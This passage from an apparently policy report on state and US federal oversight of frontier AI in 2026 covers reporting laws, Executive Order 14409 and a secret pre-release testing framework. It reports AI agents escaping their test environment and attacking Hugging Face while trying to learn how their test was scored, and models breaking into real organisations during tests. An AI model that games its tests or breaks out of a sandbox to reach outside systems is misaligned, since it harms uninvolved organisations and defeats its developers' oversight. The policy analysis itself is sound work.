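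This gives the state some information about unreleased models, but a quarterly report could still miss a fast release. If a developer found a danger the day after reporting, the next regular summary could be three months away. A model released as quickly as Astra would have been on sale for two months by then. The law calls for written updates "as appropriate", so how soon the state learns of such a danger depends largely on how developers interpret that phrase.

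Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow, so officials could miss some of the best early warnings. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, if it injured nobody, would probably count only if the damage were catastrophic or the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe.

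New York's RAISE Act is similar. Large developers will send their summaries every three months, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits before finalising the act.

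Without audits, a state can do little to check what developers report. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois will go further from 2028, when an independent auditor must examine whether each large developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls work, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit within 30 days, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. But the developer still hires the auditor, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. A compliance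 audit also won't show what next year's model will be able to do.

### Should governments see more?

Information is of little use if no official has time to interpret it. The experts who led drafting of the EU's safety chapter complained that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow frontier AI and consider what it meant for the office's work. They asked for a technical foresight unit, and for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

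According to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*, the European Commission has given contracts to METR, Epoch AI and the testing company EquiStamp to support its work on "loss of control", in which AI models escape human oversight. The researchers are building tools to help officials judge how the risk from powerful models changes. This gives the Commission expertise that it would struggle to recruit, but contractors can't replace permanent staff who understand the results and have the authority to act on them.

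Two bills in the US Congress would give the federal government more information. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would go further in one respect, by requiring developers to report an unreleased model that had shown, without prompting, that it could automate AI research or materially speed it up. Officials would then learn of such a capability when it first appears inside a laboratory.

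Either bill would probably need the president's signature, since overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin therefore suggests that Congress also hold hearings, which don't need the president's approval. Company staff would have to say under oath which models they are training and with how much computing power, but Congress would get this information only occasionally.

#### Secrecy

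Developers may object that disclosure helps their rivals. Fist and colleagues think this concern is manageable because most leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand the general technical measures. They would let companies choose whether to disclose the science and would legally require only risk management. They also accept that some breakthroughs should stay secret.

Their argument is weaker for details about a single company, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Confidential reports to a government would reduce this problem, but they would also create a new target for spies and would not help outside forecasters. California already exempts its internal-use summaries from public-records requests.

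#### Cost

Reporting is probably a small burden for developers, because the California and New York rules on internal use apply only to very large companies and require summaries of assessments those companies have already made. Governments have the harder task of recruiting and paying staff who can read the summaries. New York will charge large developers to fund its oversight.

The hospital example shows what better information could be worth. When waiting carried a 5% chance of being too late, the ministry's best choice was to act at once, at a cost of £100 million. If earlier reports from developers cut that chance to 2%, the ministry could wait instead, at an average cost of £48 million. The reports would save £52 million on this one decision, but only if the ministry read them and could act on them.

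#### Dependence on the companies

The most serious objection is that companies could control the evidence governments use to judge them. METR depended on Anthropic for access and data, and OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. METR and Epoch AI both now advise the European Commission. An evaluator that needs a company's permission for its next study has a reason to avoid upsetting that company, though this doesn't show that either group's results are wrong.

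A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on developers, because a developer could no longer shut out an evaluator whose findings it disliked. Governments could also pay for the tests themselves and use more than one evaluator. Officials could compare developers' private forecasts with independent ones. If a company repeatedly predicted later dates than outsiders did and its models kept arriving sooner than it had predicted, officials would know to adjust its next estimate to an earlier date.

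## What governments did with warnings about cyber capability in 2026

By March 2026, governments had good reason to expect AI models to get much better at hacking. AISI had estimated that the models' time horizon on hacking tasks was doubling every eight months, and OpenAI had released the first model it treated as High in hacking ability. On 26 March, Fortune reported on a leaked draft in which Anthropic claimed a large gain for Claude Mythos.

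The published rate was much too slow, however. Extrapolating at that rate from autumn 2025, even from a model twice as good as Claude Sonnet 4.5, would have given an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, but Mythos Preview completed all of AISI's longest tasks in April 2026. Officials who had read the public forecasts would have known that cyber capability was rising, but could easily have thought they had until 2028 to prepare.

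### Washington reacts to Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations in April. The US government's main testers worked at CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department. That month, the White House asked CAISI's head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days after he started, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic.

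On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security tests before deploying them. Six days later, the announcement was gone from the department's website, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The Journal's sources later said White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order.

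Officials disagreed about what the executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity should do. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, warned that overzealous testing would slow deployment. The cautious side compromised on timing. An earlier, unsigned draft had asked developers to submit models 90 days ahead, and IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* notes that the final version cut this to 30 days.

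President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, 68 days after the Mythos leak. That was quick compared with the year California took for its law, but an executive order can only direct federal agencies and invite companies to cooperate.

### What the order requires

The first part of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is about defence. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government systems and to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". The Treasury also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. The administration launched it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report August 2026 Edition* (2026), 12 days after the deadline.

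The second part, on new models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability and a threshold score. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

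The same agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners are meant to use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

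The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, not at public release, and the order sets no minimum time between the two. The full period would just fit the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice, but 30 days is a maximum, and a developer could offer a week.

The order also rules out using this part of it to create compulsory licensing. That leaves several gaps, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described to Congress in July. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the dangers. The order provides no new money. If agencies collect sensitive details about models in one place, they also create a target for the attackers they are worried about.

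### The testing centre stops publishing

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the order contains no such instruction. When asked to comment, a White House spokeswoman did not deny the report, but praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together.

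Later evidence supports the report. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped, and the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* confirmed in November that the centre was no longer publishing its research. However, the British and American institutes did publish a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 after its release in July. Officials very probably did give the instruction, and its main effect was to end public reports on American models, though the centre kept testing models internally.

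By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre remained part of the Commerce Department, so the new name alone seems to have changed little. The change in who supervised its staff was more important. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would be around when Mythos Preview came out.

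Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### A block on foreign users and a warning from five countries

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* reports that soon afterwards the Trump administration, on the advice of national security authorities, blocked "foreign nationals" from using either model. The block came within weeks of the 2 June order, which had described a voluntary system.

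Accounts of the restriction differ. The Congressional Research Service wrote on 9 July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced hacking abilities, and didn't mention nationality. Both descriptions could be accurate if Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which customers were foreign and had to cut off everyone.

It is less clear how the restriction ended. In September, TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* described weeks of conflict between Anthropic and the government after changes to the availability of Mythos 5. Anthropic released newer Fable models in the autumn, so the block didn't stop the product line. But these accounts don't establish when foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or on what conditions, so a June forecast that the block would end within a month would be hard to resolve.

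The block also hurt defenders outside the United States. A hospital in Canada or Australia faces the same attackers as one in Ohio, but would have lost access to some of the best tools for finding flaws in its own software.

Shortly after the block, the Five Eyes agencies, the signals intelligence services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a rare joint warning. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and defence. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" and urged business and political leaders to act immediately.

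The statement is hard to score as a forecast because it has no threshold and "months" could mean two or twenty. It also partly described the present, since Mythos Preview had already beaten the public trend by April. Outsiders still learned something new from it, because American intelligence agencies had had early access to Anthropic's models and their judgement probably drew on evidence that was not public.

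For a health ministry that needs two years to protect its hospitals, the statement was mainly a reason to start with quick, partial measures such as repairing known flaws.

### Breaches that the warnings had not described

The next evidence came from OpenAI's own testing. Between 11 and 13 July, agents taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

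On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar breaches. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. A malicious software package made by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. At least one breach therefore probably happened before Trump signed his order, while officials were still deciding how to prepare for AI attacks.

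The warnings were right about ability and wrong, or silent, about how it would first cause harm:

| Warning | What it anticipated | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked Anthropic draft, March | A model much better at hacking | Mythos Preview beat AISI's trend in April |
| Executive Order 14409, June | Criminals using AI to break into systems | Models broke into real systems during their developers' tests |
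| Five Eyes statement, June | Easier, faster and more complex attacks within months | Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and no person had chosen it as a target |
| OpenAI's warning, August | Astra might reach the Critical threshold | OpenAI confirmed this in September |

The Five Eyes agencies were concerned about "bad actors", and the order's section on crime covers people who use AI to break into computers. In July, though, the agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while pursuing a task their developer had set.

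A careful forecaster could have anticipated something like this. Bengio and colleagues had warned in their 2026 report that models exploit loopholes in tests, and models were clearly becoming able to attack real networks. Together, these facts raised the possibility that a model that cheats might also be able to hack its way out of the test environment.

Even a tiny risk per run adds up when developers run many tests. Suppose a model tries to cheat in 10% of its runs, and one attempt in 10,000 reaches a real outside system. The chance of a breach is then 1 in 100,000 per run, so a developer that carries out 100,000 runs should expect one breach on average and has about a 63% chance of at least one. These numbers are hypothetical, and the 63% figure assumes independent runs, whereas the July agents worked together. But published cheating rates for hacking tests are close to 10%, which should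 have drawn more attention to how well developers isolated their tests.

Governments can't tell from a model's score alone how much risk it poses during testing. Two models with the same hacking ability can pose very different risks, depending on whether they follow their instructions and whether the laboratory has properly isolated its tests or left a connection open.

### A framework that stayed secret

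On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, quoted an official as saying that the White House's AI model evaluation framework had met its deadline. The framework may still have been changing, since companies travelled to Washington that day to review the "current draft", according to Forlini (2026) in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini also reported that the White House didn't plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would know the details.

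Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a risk to national security. A person familiar with the government's briefing said that officials had not clearly defined the last two conditions. The first condition excludes open-weight models, even though nobody can recall them after release, while a government can still ask a company to withdraw or restrict a closed model. The exclusion makes sense if officials only want an early look at the most capable systems, since open models have trailed those by several months.

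Officials reportedly also told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This gives a more accurate picture of the finished product, but the review would probably have come too late to prevent the July breaches, which happened while developers were still testing their models. The order allows developers to approach the government about models "under development", so officials could ask for earlier access without changing the order.

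Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework in August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's argument that officials now choose which companies can release their products and which customers get early access, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The order's ban on licensing is evidence against this view, but the block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports it, because a company that has seen the government restrict a rival's model may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

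The government replied to the request on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of the withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages sent to AI laboratories between 25 June and 17 September that name the partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

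The dates of these messages show that officials were already clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework, so the government had begun to use its new process soon after the order. The index doesn't identify the companies or models, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra went through the process before its release on 3 September.

### The argument over secrecy

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the secrecy around the government's tests but accepts that published benchmarks could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Secrecy also helps keep the test tasks out of models' training data. In its October letter, the government claimed that disclosure could do "grave damage to national security" and that the names of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer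 lists. A White House spokesperson had earlier defended withholding even unclassified parts, telling reporters that officials didn't have to "broadcast them to everyone".

These reasons apply most strongly to the tasks and the partners' names, and much less to overall results. AISI keeps most of its hacking tasks private but still publishes success rates, time horizons and doubling times. A report that a model passed 60% of a set of secret tasks reveals little about how to defeat the government's defences.

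Secrecy mainly hurts people outside government. A forecaster with official British and American series on hacking ability could check each against the other. With only the British series, errors in AISI's tasks are harder to notice. Hickok points out that smaller AI companies, academics and journalists cannot know where the threshold is or whether the government applies it consistently. Security staff at companies that run critical infrastructure may not know either, although they are among the people the order is meant to help.

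Officials could recover some of the lost information with little security risk by publishing a quarterly count of models above the threshold, or by releasing each model's score six months late. Delayed scores would still let forecasters fit a trend and check their old predictions. The scores would reveal something to foreign intelligence services, such as which models are most worth stealing, but those services can already learn much of that from developers' announcements.

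#### One agency on both sides

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and judges whether a model meets it. If the NSA's benchmark had a serious flaw, nobody outside the process could find it. FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified both contained many faulty tasks, which people discovered partly because others were using the results.

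The order's wording partly supports the objection. The NSA develops the benchmarks with the Treasury and CISA, so it doesn't write the standard alone. But the order has agencies "determine the threshold" and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. That phrase could mean the decision about a particular model or the choice of the threshold itself. If it means the threshold, the director controls the most important part of the standard. Under either reading, the order requires the director to consult the head of CISA and several other officials, but it doesn't list the Treasury among them or give any of them a veto.

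The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The federation also wants the government's standards institute to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Review by the centres would catch more technical errors but cause some delay. It would do less for independence from the government, because the centres work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA.

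### The position in December 2026

By December, the warnings had done more to improve what the American government could see than to prevent harm. Within about four months of the Mythos leak, the government had built a clearinghouse for software flaws, a process for examining some models before release and a way to give selected defenders early access. At the pace AISI later estimated, models' hacking horizons would have grown by about 85% in that time. GOLD EAGLE and the trusted partners may have stopped some attacks, but there is no public evidence that they did, and the July breaches happened before the framework was ready.

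After the breaches, the administration relied mostly on the companies. In September, Trump asked the leading developers to sign a voluntary pact and practise what he called "tremendous self-policing". His administration has not said how it will monitor them. In October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026) and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. He has also asked his science and technology advisers for a report on the risks.

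The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the testing centre still had no permanent head. The director of its parent institute was also running the centre, whose officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the withheld records. It was Britain's AISI that told the public, on 1 December, that two American models could break into its hardest simulated network.
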